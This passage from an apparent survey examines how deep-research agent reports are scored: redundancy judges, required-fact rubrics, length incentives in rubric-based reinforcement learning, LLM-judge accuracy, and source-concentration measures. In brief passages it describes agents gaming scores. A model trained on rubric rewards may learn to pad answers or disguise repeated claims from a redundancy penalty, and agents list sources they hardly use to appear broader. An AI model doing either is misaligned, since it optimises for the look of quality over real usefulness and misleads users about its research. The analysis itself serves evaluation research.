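Jia and colleagues adapt the pairwise method to compare whole sections. They call the score distinctness because a higher score means less overlap. Before forming pairs, they remove the executive summary and any section whose title marks it as a conclusion, such as "key takeaways". They also remove sections shorter than 200 characters and sections in which more than 30% of the words are web addresses. This filtering is safer than dropping the first and last paragraphs, and it would keep all four sections of the Norvale report if they were long enough.

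The method then draws up to 30 pairs of sections at random, has the judge score each from 0 to 4 with a similar prompt, and multiplies the average by 25 to get a score out of 100. A report with eight eligible sections has only 28 pairs, so the judge can often check all of them. The method also counts the pairs that score 0 or 1, lists the worst pairs with the judge's explanations, and records the full distribution of scores, but the main results tables contain only the average.

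The 2026 evaluation compared Nomad with OpenAI's o3-deep-research and the open-source agent GPT Researcher. The agents wrote about two topics, global health and research on language-model agents, using either a supplied set of documents or the web. The comparison covers 35 reports per system in each of these four settings. Nomad had the highest overall quality in all four, scoring 59.8 to 63.1, but the lowest distinctness, at 56.7 to 63.6 compared with 69.9 to 85.8 for the other two systems. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness of their report writer. Nomad writes its sections one after another with the earlier text in view, so parallel drafting can't explain the low distinctness.

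Differences between three systems could have many causes. A second experiment is more informative because it changed only the model that explores the material, from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5.

| Topic and material | Quality, o3 | Quality, GPT-5 | Distinctness, o3 | Distinctness, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, supplied documents | 60.1 | 66.0 | 61.1 | 57.6 |
| AI agents, supplied documents | 63.1 | 72.0 | 63.6 | 57.0 |
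| Health, web | 61.6 | 63.0 | 56.7 | 52.1 |
| AI agents, web | 59.8 | 69.3 | 57.2 | 51.0 |

Quality rose and distinctness fell in every setting. A developer who tracked only the quality score would have adopted GPT-5 without noticing that the reports had become more repetitive. (GPT-5 may still have been the better choice, because the gains in quality were mostly larger.)

The quality score was unlikely to reflect the change in repetition. For each section, the judge ticks statements from a fixed list, such as "Contains noticeable reasoning gaps", and each ticked statement adds or subtracts points. The list covers analysis, originality, coverage, usefulness for action and presentation, but not repetition. The experiment shows that the quality score can improve while repetition gets worse. It doesn't show that a judge would miss repetition if instructed to look for it.

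On the original scale from 0 to 4, Nomad's distinctness scores run from about 2.3 to 2.5, well below the 3.15 of Gemini's 2025 reports. The lower scores don't mean that Nomad is more repetitive than Gemini was, because sections contain more material than most paragraphs, so two sections are more likely to overlap.

### Conciseness as one item among many

Asking the judge about repetition once, after it has read the whole report, takes much less compute. *TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for reports that combine text with charts and images, does this with an item called "Conciseness & Redundancy", scored from 1 to 10. A report gets 9 or 10 if nearly every paragraph contributes something new, and 5 or 6 if it has noticeable repetition and could be much shorter without losing content. The judge must justify the score with evidence from the report and suggest improvements if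 any writing score is 6 or lower.

The item covers wordiness, filler and repetition, so a low score doesn't show which one is the problem. The item also covers whether the report is as succinct as the user's query allows, but the prompt for this part of the evaluation includes only the report, so the judge has to guess how much detail the user wanted.

Three rounds of averaging then reduce the effect of the conciseness score. Conciseness is one of four items in writing quality, writing quality is one of five text scores, and the text average counts for half of the overall score. If a report's conciseness falls from 9 to 5 and everything else stays the same, writing quality drops by 10 points out of 100, the text average by 2 and the overall score by 1.

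GPT-5.2 judged the writing quality of nine systems, most of them using models from late 2025, and their average scores ranged only from 66.9 to 72.2. If two systems had differed by four points in conciseness, the gap between their averages would have been twice that range, unless the other three items offset this. The systems may have been about equally concise, or the judge may have failed to distinguish them, but we can't tell which from the combined score.

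In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) assess repetition with a single yes/no question, one of ten about presentation. They adapted it from the definition of redundancy that Fan's team uses, and recaps and summaries don't count against a report. The first drafts of five agents, all based on 2025 models, averaged between 89.6 and 99.9 out of 100 for presentation on three sets of research questions.

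Scores this high leave little room for differences in repetition. LangChain's open-source agent scored at least 99.5 on each set. Each failed question lowers a report's score by 10 points, so at most 5% of that agent's reports on any set can have failed the question about repetition. Its reports may have had that little repetition, but a yes/no question also needs a threshold, and a judge may reasonably pass a long report that repeats only one or two paragraphs. Pairwise scoring can detect such repetition when the pair is in the sample.

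### Do the scores match what people notice?

To check their measure, Fan and colleagues had three experts score 120 reports from Qwen's agent. The judge's redundancy score differed from the experts' average by 0.31 points per report on a 0-to-4 scale. Such a small difference may not show close agreement when most scores lie near the top of the scale.

Suppose the experts' scores were spread evenly between 3 and 4. Someone who gave every report 3.5 without reading it would be off by only 0.25 on average, which is better than the judge's 0.31. The actual spread may have been wider, which would make the judge's result more impressive, but the researchers don't report it, so we can't tell whether the judge did better than a constant guess. A correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' would have been more informative, because a constant guess can't produce a positive correlation.

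The figure is probably also too favourable, because the researchers adjusted the prompt by hand until the judge's scores came close to the experts' on those 120 reports, then reported the deviation on the same reports. All 120 reports came from one agent, so the check doesn't cover the longer reports from Gemini, which had the most repetition by this measure.

In a second check, experts ranked three reports for each of the 120 queries. The automatic ranking matched theirs exactly 61% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance. But the automatic ranking used both the quality scores and the redundancy score, so this result doesn't show how much the redundancy score contributed.

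Random errors in the judge's scores largely cancel out over 100 reports, so Gemini's score, 0.35 below Qwen's, is unlikely to be noise. The 0.02 gap between OpenAI and Qwen is too small to show a real difference. Systematic errors would not cancel out. If Gemini's reports return to the same examples more often than the others do, and the judge takes off a point each time, Gemini could score lower even if its reports were no more redundant.

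A more direct test would be to plant repetition in a report and see whether its score falls. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) does something similar for metrics that measure how new a scientific paper is compared with earlier ones. It plants the paper's content in the earlier papers, either copied exactly or paraphrased, and checks whether the paper's novelty score drops as it should.

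Two methods based on embeddings detected copies and paraphrases almost perfectly. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. Another method, which ranks papers in a tournament of pairwise comparisons, reacted to any insertion. The benchmark could detect this fault because it included a control in which the planted claims came from an unrelated paper. A test for reports would need a similar control, such as a new paragraph of the same length as the repeated one. Otherwise, a judge that scores longer reports lower would appear to detect repetition.

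Embeddings could also remove the need for a limit of 30 pairs. Comparing the embeddings of all 435 pairs in a 30-paragraph report takes very little computation, and only the most similar pairs would then go to an LLM judge. Those would almost certainly include the six repeated paragraphs from the earlier example. In the novelty tests, though, the methods were unreliable when the overlap was in the ideas rather than the wording. The first filter could therefore miss two sections that reach the same conclusion through different arguments, and they would never reach the judge.

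## Required-fact rubrics and the reward for length

An LLM judge that grades "comprehensiveness" has to decide what a report should contain. A required-fact rubric lists in advance the facts or inferences that a report on a given question must include, so the judge only has to check for each item. This makes grading much more specific, but it measures only coverage. A report loses no points for repeating a required fact, and a longer report has more chances to include the required items.

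### Where the items come from

People wrote every rubric item in *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 101 research requests and 2,593 items, with 20 to 43 items per request. One person drafted each request and its rubric, a second returned them for revision until they were good enough, and a third made the final changes. The writers had strong technical backgrounds but weren't specialists in each subject. They gave every item a weight from −5 to 5, with negative weights for faults.

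One request is to decide whether social media has done society more good or more harm. Its rubric includes these items:

| Item (shortened) | Weight |
|---|---|
| Identifies at least five areas of society, such as mental health or the economy | +5 |
| Covers laws or regulation in at least one area | +3 |
| Makes blanket statements without citations, especially about mental health | −4 |

The judge gives item $i$ a mark $m_i$ of 1 if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. With weights $w_i$, the score is

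$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Suppose a report covers five areas, omits regulation and makes a few uncited blanket statements, which the judge marks as a partial match (0.5). On these three items it scores (5 + 0 − 2) / 8, or 37.5%. Sharma and colleagues also tried yes/no grading, which counts a partial match as "no". This removes the penalty and raises the score to 62.5%.

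DeepResearch Bench II, a 2026 successor to Du and colleagues' benchmark, uses rubric items extracted automatically from investigative articles by experts. People then revised the items and spent more than 400 hours on expert review. As Meituan describes it, the benchmark has 9,430 items for 132 tasks, or about 71 per task. An item passes only if the report contains the required fact or inference, and any required figure must appear explicitly. On the portfolio management task, for example, Meituan's own report missed the requirements on Treynor, an economist known for a measure of return relative to market risk, and on constant proportion portfolio insurance, a rule for moving money between risky and safe assets.

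The items in *RubricAtlas* come from 3,079 Chinese financial research reports, sorted into 99 types. Within each type, a language model looked for questions that recur across reports on different companies or policies. For oil and gas producers, one such question is which verifiable capabilities give a company an advantage over its rivals, and whether that advantage can last. The rubric for this question uses nine yes/no checkpoints to cover three required results: capabilities backed by figures, a comparison with named rivals on the same measures, and the conditions that could sustain or erode the advantage.

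A report that uses an industry average in place of named rivals gets zero for the whole comparison. If it passes every checkpoint on capabilities and half of those on lasting advantage, it scores (1 + 0 + 0.5) / 3, or 50%, on the question.

### What specific items settle

Judges agree much better on specific items than on general faults. In *RubricAtlas*, two judge models gave the same verdict on 85.4% of checkpoints, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. When the same models looked for faults such as overstated causal claims, the median kappa across ten rules was only 0.16. Some of the difference may be because the faults were rarer and one model ran with a lower reasoning setting when it looked for them.

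The results still depend on which facts someone chooses to require. A typical expert report covers only 54% of the questions that recur in reports of its type. When agents were scored only on the questions addressed by the report behind each task, their scores rose by 10.5 points on average and their ranking changed considerably. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with the ranking based on all the questions, compared with 0.81 for random selections of the same number of questions. A good report may therefore lose points on a benchmark that draws each task's items from a single article, as DeepResearch Bench II does, because it covers different points than the article does.

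The number of items a report passes also doesn't show which ones it covers. Huang and colleagues use 44,102 items, about 306 per task, each stating a relationship between two Wikipedia topics. The items form a tree, so a report that touches on many branches can pass as many items as one that follows a few branches in detail. They score breadth and depth separately and combine them as $\sqrt{\text{breadth} \times \text{depth}}$. Repeating a fact doesn't change either score.

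### Stating a fact four times

Suppose a rubric lists 40 facts of equal weight, with no negative items. The table compares four invented reports.

| Report | Words | Facts covered | Coverage | Facts per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: states 30 facts once | 3,000 | 30 | 75% | 10.0 |
| B: states the same 30 facts four times | 12,000 | 30 | 75% | 2.5 |
| C: adds 9,000 words and four new facts to A | 12,000 | 34 | 85% | 2.8 |
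| D: states 10 facts in a short note | 500 | 10 | 25% | 20.0 |

Reports A and B get the same score, although B takes four times as long to read. C gets the highest score, but its extra text supplies only 0.44 required facts per thousand words. Adding text can never lower the score under a rubric like this if the judge makes no mistakes.

The last column is a simple measure of economy. If a report covers $F$ required facts in $L$ words, then

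$$E = \frac{1000\,F}{L}$$

Economy separates A from B, but it can't replace coverage, because D would score best by leaving out most of the answer. Every explanation or caveat that isn't on the list of required facts also lowers the score. Economy is most useful for comparing reports on the same question with similar coverage.

The 2025 results from Sharma and colleagues allow a rough version of this calculation, using points of the benchmark score instead of facts:

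| Agent (2025) | Mean words | Score | Points per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 7,519 | 67.7 | 9.0 |
| OpenAI | 6,270 | 66.4 | 10.6 |
| Perplexity | 1,829 | 56.6 | 30.9 |

Perplexity's reports scored 84% as high as Gemini's with 24% of the words. Gemini's reports were 5,690 words longer and scored 11.1 points higher, a gain of about two points per thousand extra words. Some readers would want the longer report for that gain and others would prefer the shorter one, but Gemini gets the higher benchmark score either way.

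Scores have since risen. In Meituan's tests from September 2026, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, LongCat-DeepResearch scored 79.8 on the same benchmark, ChatGPT's agent 74.2, Claude's 72.9 and Gemini's 64.9.

Meituan also tested its agent without the editor that merges repeated material. On subsets of the tasks, the score fell from 48.68 to 48.60 on DeepResearch Bench II and from 79.14 to 78.00 on ResearchRubrics. The editor does other work too, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, but removing the editor made almost no difference on DeepResearch Bench II.

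Negative items could change this, because with them a report can lose points for additional text. Sharma and colleagues allow them for verbosity and irrelevant material as well as for errors. But only 7.8% of their items concern the quality of communication, and repetition would be at most one of several considerations in that group. The negative criteria in *RubricAtlas* target poor substitutes for an analysis, such as the industry average, and they rarely apply. One judge triggered 262 of 25,164, and the other triggered 151.

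### Do longer reports score higher?

Longer reports tend to score higher, but length explains only a small part of the variation. Sharma and colleagues found correlations of 0.20 to 0.28 between length and score for Gemini and OpenAI, which means length accounts for 4–8% of the variation. The correlation for Perplexity was weaker and could have been due to chance. They suggest that fuller reports may satisfy more items, or that judges may favour length even when they check specific items. Different requests also call for reports of different lengths, which could produce a correlation by itself.

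*RubricAtlas* deals with that last problem by adjusting for differences between tasks and between agents. A report twice as long as another scored about 6.4 points higher with one judge and 4.0 points higher with the other. This is only an association, and padding had no detectable effect in a direct test. The researchers made 30 reports 40% longer by adding text that was either irrelevant or copied from the same report, and the average score changes ranged from 0.0 to 1.1 points.

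This suggests that length helps mainly by bringing in new content. But the experiment could rule out only effects above about three points, and the association between length and score for the first judge would predict a gain of 3.1 points from 40% more text. So padding may still earn a small reward. The padding in the experiment was also easy to recognise. The researchers didn't test text that stays on topic and sounds informative but adds nothing, which is closer to what a fluent agent is likely to write.

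### Answer relevance as a counterweight

One way to discourage padding is to count the paragraphs that don't help answer the question. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, study ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions that does this. It has two measures of content:

$$\text{answer recall} = \frac{\text{required points covered}}{\text{all required points}}$$

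$$\text{answer relevance} = \frac{\text{paragraphs that directly address the question}}{\text{all paragraphs}}$$

Answer recall scores a report against a list of required facts. A language model writes the list for each question by pooling and merging candidate points. For answer relevance, the judge reads the whole report and flags irrelevant paragraphs. Hwang and colleagues report that, in an initial inspection, agents strayed off topic more often than they made things up. The overall score averages these two measures and two citation measures.

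If a report has 20 paragraphs, all relevant, adding five on a side issue would reduce answer relevance to 20 / 25, or 80%, and lower the overall score by five points. If the five new paragraphs repeated earlier ones, answer relevance would stay at 100%, because each of them addresses the question.

Repetition can even raise the measure. If 18 of a report's 20 paragraphs are relevant, it scores 90%. Repeating all 18 raises the score to 36 / 38, or 95%, and nearly doubles the report's length. Sentence 6 of the Norvale report would also pass, because the running costs of electric buses are relevant to whether the city should buy them.

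A stricter version could require each paragraph to address the question and add something not in earlier paragraphs. The judge would then have to compare passages, as it does for the pairwise redundancy score. Relevance alone is hard to judge. When Hwang and colleagues compared pairs of reports, the experts' relevance marks gave the same result as the judge's in only 43% to 55% of cases.

### When the judge misapplies an item

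A coverage score also depends on whether the judge can recognise the required fact in a long report. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,615 items from three deep research benchmarks, including ResearchRubrics and DeepResearch Bench II. For each item, the model read a report, averaging 7,100 tokens, and decided whether the report satisfied that item. Two groups of annotators had independently labelled every item and resolved their disagreements.

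The researchers scored each judge by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of satisfied items that the judge passes and the share of unsatisfied items that it fails. A judge that passes every item gets 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 94.7%, about the same as the annotators before they resolved their disagreements (94.5%). Claude Opus 4.7 got 91.7% and GPT-5.4 got 91.4%. GPT-5.4 did better on items about format (95.1%) than on items about logic (86.4%).

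Errors at this rate matter more for one report than for a leaderboard. If a judge gets 5.3% of items wrong at random, a score based on 71 items has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. Averaging over the 132 tasks in DeepResearch Bench II reduces this to about 0.2 points, but averaging doesn't correct for a judge that is consistently too lenient or too strict.

Peng and colleagues found that judges sometimes accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement, and sometimes added a condition that wasn't in the rubric item. On research reports, Gemini and GPT-5.4 tended to be lenient, while Claude was strict about facts and formatting. Accepting partial evidence might favour long reports, which contain more passages that come close to what an item requires, but this is a conjecture.

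The errors of these three models overlapped by only 16.1% on average, so a panel of different models might correct more mistakes than repeated votes by one model. Repeated votes brought only modest gains on research reports.

These accuracies are probably somewhat higher than a benchmark would achieve in practice, because Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original items as ambiguous or impossible to verify. For example, an item that requires the "most up-to-date" information has no clear answer unless it specifies a date or source.

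The wording of an item also affects how well judges apply it. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with human graders using macro F1, which accounts for both wrong passes and missed ones and has a maximum of 1. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 2025 judge they considered most reliable, agreement on yes/no verdicts was 0.70 to 0.73 for items without examples. Adding a few short examples raised it to 0.72 to 0.76. When a language model expanded the items with further details and qualifications, agreement dropped to 0.51 to 0.56. An expanded item may require more than the original, so part of the drop could come from a change in the task.

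### Predicting the verdict without the report

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* that the wording of a rubric item partly predicts the judge's verdict. They trained a classifier on rubric items and the judge's verdicts, without showing it the answers. It predicted verdicts on new items better than chance, both on ResearchRubrics and on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. On HealthBench, its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%.

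This alone doesn't show that the judge ignores the answers. Some requirements are harder to meet, and a classifier that learned to recognise them would beat chance even if every verdict were correct.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further tests on HealthBench. In one, they gave the judge 493 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair written to satisfy a rubric item and the other to violate it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of pairs. In the other test, they kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the item. The verdict changed as expected in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct, since an answer that never mentions a drug fails both "recommends the drug" and "advises against the drug".

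The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, so these failure rates are a poor guide to current judges. Peng and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, also small and older, scored 51.6% on research reports, barely better than chance, while the newer Qwen3.5-9B scored 88.1%. Reversing items would still be useful with a stronger judge, because it can reveal verdicts that depend too much on the wording.

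### Rubrics as training rewards

The reward for length matters more when developers use rubric scores to train agents. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. An agent first researches each question and turns its findings into a list of requirements. A judge then marks each requirement as met or unmet. The reward $R$ is the share of requirements that the answer meets, and its formula has no term for length.

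During training, the model writes four answers to each question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

A positive $A_i$ makes similar answers more likely in future. Suppose the rubric has 20 items, three answers meet 12 of them and the fourth meets 13. The rewards are 0.60 and 0.65, so the fourth answer gets an $A_i$ of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. These values are the same whether meeting the thirteenth item took 20 more words or 5,000. Training also includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but the penalty is averaged per token, so it isn't automatically larger for a longer answer.

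The formula shows that the model has an incentive to write more, but it doesn't show that answers get longer. The model could instead learn to choose better facts at the same length, and a limit on output length would restrict how long answers could get.

A developer could counter the incentive by charging for length:

$$R' = R - \lambda\,\frac{L}{1000}$$

In a rubric with 20 items, each item adds 0.05 to the reward. If the length penalty $\lambda$ is 0.01 per 1,000 words, covering another item raises the reward only if it takes fewer than 5,000 words. If $\lambda$ is 0.05, the limit is 1,000 words. A high penalty would also discourage useful explanations and caveats that aren't in the rubric. Penalizing only repeated claims would avoid this, but the model would learn to repeat claims in ways the redundancy measure doesn't detect.

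## Reliance on a few sources

Four of the six citations in the Norvale report lead to the bus maker's brochure. A judge that grades the report on clarity or coverage has little reason to count these citations, but a program can easily do so. It is harder to choose a measure of how much a report depends on its main sources, and some common measures rank reports in the wrong order.

### What counts as concentration

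Source concentration is how much a report relies on some of its sources more than others, which isn't quite the same as how few it has. A report with fifty sources may take most of its figures from one, while a report with only five may cite them all equally often.

Concentration also doesn't measure the quality of the sources. If an independent laboratory had written the bus brochure, the Norvale report would be just as concentrated but easier to trust.

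Separate pages don't always provide separate evidence, either. Suppose the agent had cited four news articles that each repeat the brochure's figures. The six citations would then lead to six different pages, but the case for the buses would still depend on one manufacturer.

For example, a report on deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, could cite dozens of papers and still draw on the same few observations. *Thirty years of primordial deuterium abundances* (2026) counts how often the literature mentions each gas cloud in which astronomers have measured deuterium. Some clouds appear hundreds of times because later papers reanalyse and compile earlier measurements. The mentions are as concentrated as if they were spread evenly over about 16 clouds.

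Sometimes a report should rely mostly on one source. If a user asks how much notice a landlord must give under a particular statute, the statute settles the question. Citing ten law-firm blogs that paraphrase it would lower the concentration of citations without adding evidence. A report on a country's population can reasonably take most of its figures from the census.

*Super Research* (2026), a benchmark for highly complex questions, allows a single paragraph to rely on one source but penalises a report that relies mainly on one source throughout, because such a report is probably just a summary of that source. Most other measures ignore where in the report the citations appear.

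### Four measures and three reports

Suppose a report cites $N$ distinct sources, with $c_i$ citations to source $i$. The share of source $i$ is $s_i = c_i / \sum_j c_j$, and $\bar{c}$ is the average number of citations per source. Four measures are common:

- the number of distinct sources, $N$
- the share of the largest source, $\max_i s_i$
- the Gini index, $G = \dfrac{1}{2N^2\bar{c}} \sum_i \sum_j |c_i - c_j|$
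- the effective number of sources, $N_{\text{eff}} = \dfrac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$

The Gini index measures how unequally citations are spread across the cited sources. It is 0 when every source gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one of many sources gets nearly all of them. The effective number is the number of equally cited sources that would produce the same concentration. Its denominator is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to measure how much a few companies dominate a market.

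The table applies these measures to three invented reports. Report A cites three sources 20 times each. Report B cites one source 22 times and 19 others twice each. Report C is the same as A, with 17 more sources cited once each.

| Measure | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 60 | 60 | 77 |
| Distinct sources | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of the largest | 33% | 37% | 26% |
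| Gini index | 0 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Effective number | 3.0 | 6.4 | 4.9 |

For report B, the sum of squared shares is (22² + 19 × 2²) / 60², or 0.156, and 1 / 0.156 is 6.4.

Report A has the best Gini index of the three, although it relies entirely on three sources. Report C has all of A's evidence and more, but scores worst because the index compares cited sources only with one another. Sources that a report leaves out have no effect on its score, while a source cited only once makes the distribution more unequal.

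*Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale* (2026) separates absolute measures, such as the effective number, from relative ones, such as the Gini index. Predatory journals typically charge authors for publication without reviewing their work properly. The effective number of venues was 26 for predatory citations and 120 for legitimate ones. After checking both kinds of measure, the researchers concluded only that predatory citations go to a smaller absolute number of venues, and they rejected the broader claim that these citations are "far more concentrated".

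The same problem occurs with real agents. *Robo-Reporters* (2026) compares AI agents that work as journalists. Among four agents, the one built with CrewAI had the lowest Gini index (0.237), but it cited the fewest domains (94) and took 20.2% of its citations from Wikipedia. The Claude agent had a higher index (0.300) even though it cited 139 domains and took only 10.4% of its citations from Wikipedia.

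*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) found a similar contradiction in news citations from March to May 2025. Perplexity's models had a higher Gini index than Google's (0.77 vs. 0.69), but their top 20 outlets received a smaller share of citations (28.5% vs. 31.9%). Perplexity's models cited more outlets (1,430 vs. 881), and the many outlets cited only once or twice raised their Gini index.

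The effective number avoids this error, so it's a better choice when only one figure can be reported. Reporting it with the largest share and the number of sources is safer still. None of these measures shows whether a citation supports the main conclusion or a passing remark. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) similarly notes that citation frequency doesn't measure a source's credibility or its contribution to the answer.

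A more direct check would be to remove the largest source and see which claims lose their only support. In the Norvale report, the brochure is the only source for the price, the running costs and the normal range. Without it, the report would still have evidence about soot but no financial case for the buses.

### Pages, websites and owners

Every measure depends on what counts as one source. In the study of brand answers, 18.4% of domains accounted for 80% of the citations. When the researchers counted hosts instead, treating subdomains of the same site as separate sources, 21.0% of hosts accounted for 80%.

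Grouping sources by owner can change the effective number more. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) assigns news websites to their owners and measures each owner's share of the traffic. In the median country of the 42 with good data, traffic was as concentrated as if 5.8 equally large owners shared it. A report could cite five newspapers and get an effective number of five, even if one company owns them all.

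For a single report, counting individual documents is usually the best start. Two papers on the same university website may be independent, so counting by website would exaggerate the concentration. Two articles from the same trade association are less likely to be independent, and no simple rule will handle both cases well.

### DEER's reference diversity score

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, score reports on 50 expert-level tasks. Along with checking claims against their sources, they measure reference diversity, which is meant to show whether the evidence depends too heavily on a few documents:

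$$\text{Diversity} = 10 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{HHI} - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}\right)$$

When a report cites all its sources equally often, the HHI equals $1/N$ and the score is 10. Because the score adjusts for the number of sources, it has the same weakness as the Gini index. Report A scores 10, report B 8.9 and report C 8.4, and adding 17 sources to A lowers its score.

The score is also lenient towards a dominant source. The Norvale report gets 7.5 although two thirds of its citations are to the brochure. A report with 30 citations to one document and one citation to each of 30 others would get 7.7. The formula divides zero by zero when a report has only one source, so that case needs a special rule.

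Han and colleagues partly make up for this with a separate score for reference amount. They count the sources that support at least one claim, $N_s$, and convert the count to a score from 1 to 10:

$$\text{Amount} = \min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{\max(N_s - 1,\, 0)}{4} \right\rfloor + 1,\; 10\right)$$

If all their sources support claims, A scores 1 and B and C each score 5. Any report needs 37 supporting sources to get full marks.

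Together, the two scores rank A and B correctly. Diversity is one of five parts of the information integrity dimension, and reference amount is one of four parts of information sufficiency. The final score averages seven dimensions. If the parts count equally and the reports are otherwise identical, A gains 0.03 points overall from its better diversity score and B gains 0.14 from its larger number of sources. These effects are tiny on a 10-point scale, so anyone interested in sourcing should look at the separate scores.

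Han and colleagues found that the deep research systems they tested, all based on 2025 models, scored low on reference amount when GPT-5-mini checked the sources. They take this as a sign that the systems rely on a small number of references. An example breakdown in the conference slides for *DEER* lists a reference amount score of 4.2 out of 10. A score of 4 corresponds to 13 to 16 supporting sources, which is low by the benchmark's standard but far more than in the Norvale report. The score also doesn't show whether a report relied mostly on one of those sources.

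### DeepTRACE and sources a report doesn't need

An agent can make its research look broader by listing pages it hardly uses. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, measure this in two ways. Their measure of uncited sources is the share of listed sources that no statement cites. Their other measure, source necessity, is based on what the pages contain. GPT-5 checks every statement against every listed page, whether or not the statement cites that page. The researchers then look for the smallest set of sources that could support all the supported statements:

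$$\text{Source necessity} = \frac{\text{sources in the smallest sufficient set}}{\text{sources listed}}$$

In the worked example, three of the five listed sources cover every statement that the other two support, so source necessity is 60%.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues collected these results on 27 August 2025, so they describe products that have since changed.

| Agent (August 2025) | Sources listed | Uncited | Necessary |
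|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| You.com deep research | 57.2 | 66.3% | 63.2% |
| You.com ARI | 198.6 | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 14.5% | 33.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 32.6% | 31.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 57.5% | 5.5% |

A necessity figure can be low either because the listed pages all support the same statements or because they support almost nothing. Perplexity's 5.5% probably reflects the second problem, since 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support in any listed source.

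The necessity figures look doubtful, so the definition is safer to use than the ranking. A report can't need more sources than it has statements, because one source per statement is always enough. Yet 42.7% of ARI's 199 sources is about 85, and its reports averaged only 39 statements. Averaging percentages over reports of very different sizes could explain part of this gap, but the calculation may also have departed from the definition. *DeepTRACE* describes it as finding a minimum vertex cover, a graph theory problem related to, but different from, finding the smallest sufficient set of sources.

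Even when calculated correctly, source necessity doesn't measure concentration. A report that relied on one source for every statement would score 100%. The measure also discourages corroboration. In the Norvale report, the brochure and the air survey are necessary and the trial report is not, so source necessity is two out of three, or 67%. If the agent added an independent study that confirmed the running costs, the score would drop to 50%, even though the report would be more reliable.

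### Concentration across thousands of answers

Most published measurements of source concentration come from studies of AI search engines, which give shorter answers than deep research agents. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) sent 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines.

| Engine | Sources per answer | Distinct domains | Gini index |
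|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 3,964 | 0.648 |
| Gemini | 7.3 | 2,369 | 0.595 |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 1,750 | 0.563 |
| Copilot | 8.4 | 3,286 | 0.492 |

ChatGPT had the highest Gini index but also cited the most domains, so the index alone doesn't show that it relied on a narrower range of websites. Across all four engines, the 25 most cited domains received 23.8% of the citations, while 59.1% of domains appeared only once. Wikipedia was the most cited domain, with about 3.6% of all citations.

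Differences between platforms can be much larger. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) examines 17,211 citations and finds that the top 20 domains received 70.8% of the citations from Baidu's Wenxin but only 20.5% of those from DeepSeek. Wenxin took a fifth of its citations from Baijiahao, a publishing platform that Baidu also owns.

Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, report a similar contrast from June and July 2026. For Chinese questions, the Gini index was 0.895 for Baidu's AI overviews and 0.500 for Google's. The most-cited host received 27.1% of Baidu's references and 6.6% of Google's.

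These shares don't fit the method Li and colleagues describe, in which each host counts at most once per overview. Baidu's overviews averaged 15 hosts, so a host that appeared in every overview would have only 6.7% of the total. The published shares may include repeated appearances within an overview. Baidu's results may well be more concentrated than Google's, but the figures need checking.

All these audits pool the citations from many answers, so their figures can differ greatly from the concentration within a single report. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports with 60 citations each. If each report cites one document 60 times, and no two reports cite the same document, the pooled effective number of sources is 1,000, even though each report depends on a single source. If every report cites the same 20 documents three times each, the pooled effective number is 20, which matches the number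 of sources each report draws on evenly.

*Web search in Latin America* (2026), which finds that language models use less local and less diverse news than search engines, measures concentration across responses directly. If $S_i$ is the set of news outlets in response $i$ and there are $n$ responses, the concentration is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i|\,|S_j|}$$

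$C$ is the probability that two outlets are the same when we pick two different responses at random and then one outlet at random from each. The effective number of outlets is $1/C$. Because $S_i$ only records which outlets appear, four citations to the same outlet in one response count as one.

Figures pooled across many reports matter to publishers and to anyone worried that millions of people will get their news from the same few outlets. But someone deciding whether to trust a particular report needs the figures for that report.

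### Do few sources cause repetition?

Fan and colleagues attribute repetition to sourcing, writing that agents often depend too much on limited sources and recycle the same content in several sections with superficial changes. This is plausible, because an agent with only one useful document may have little new to put in a later section. But they measured quality, redundancy and factual support, none of which shows how concentrated the citations were.

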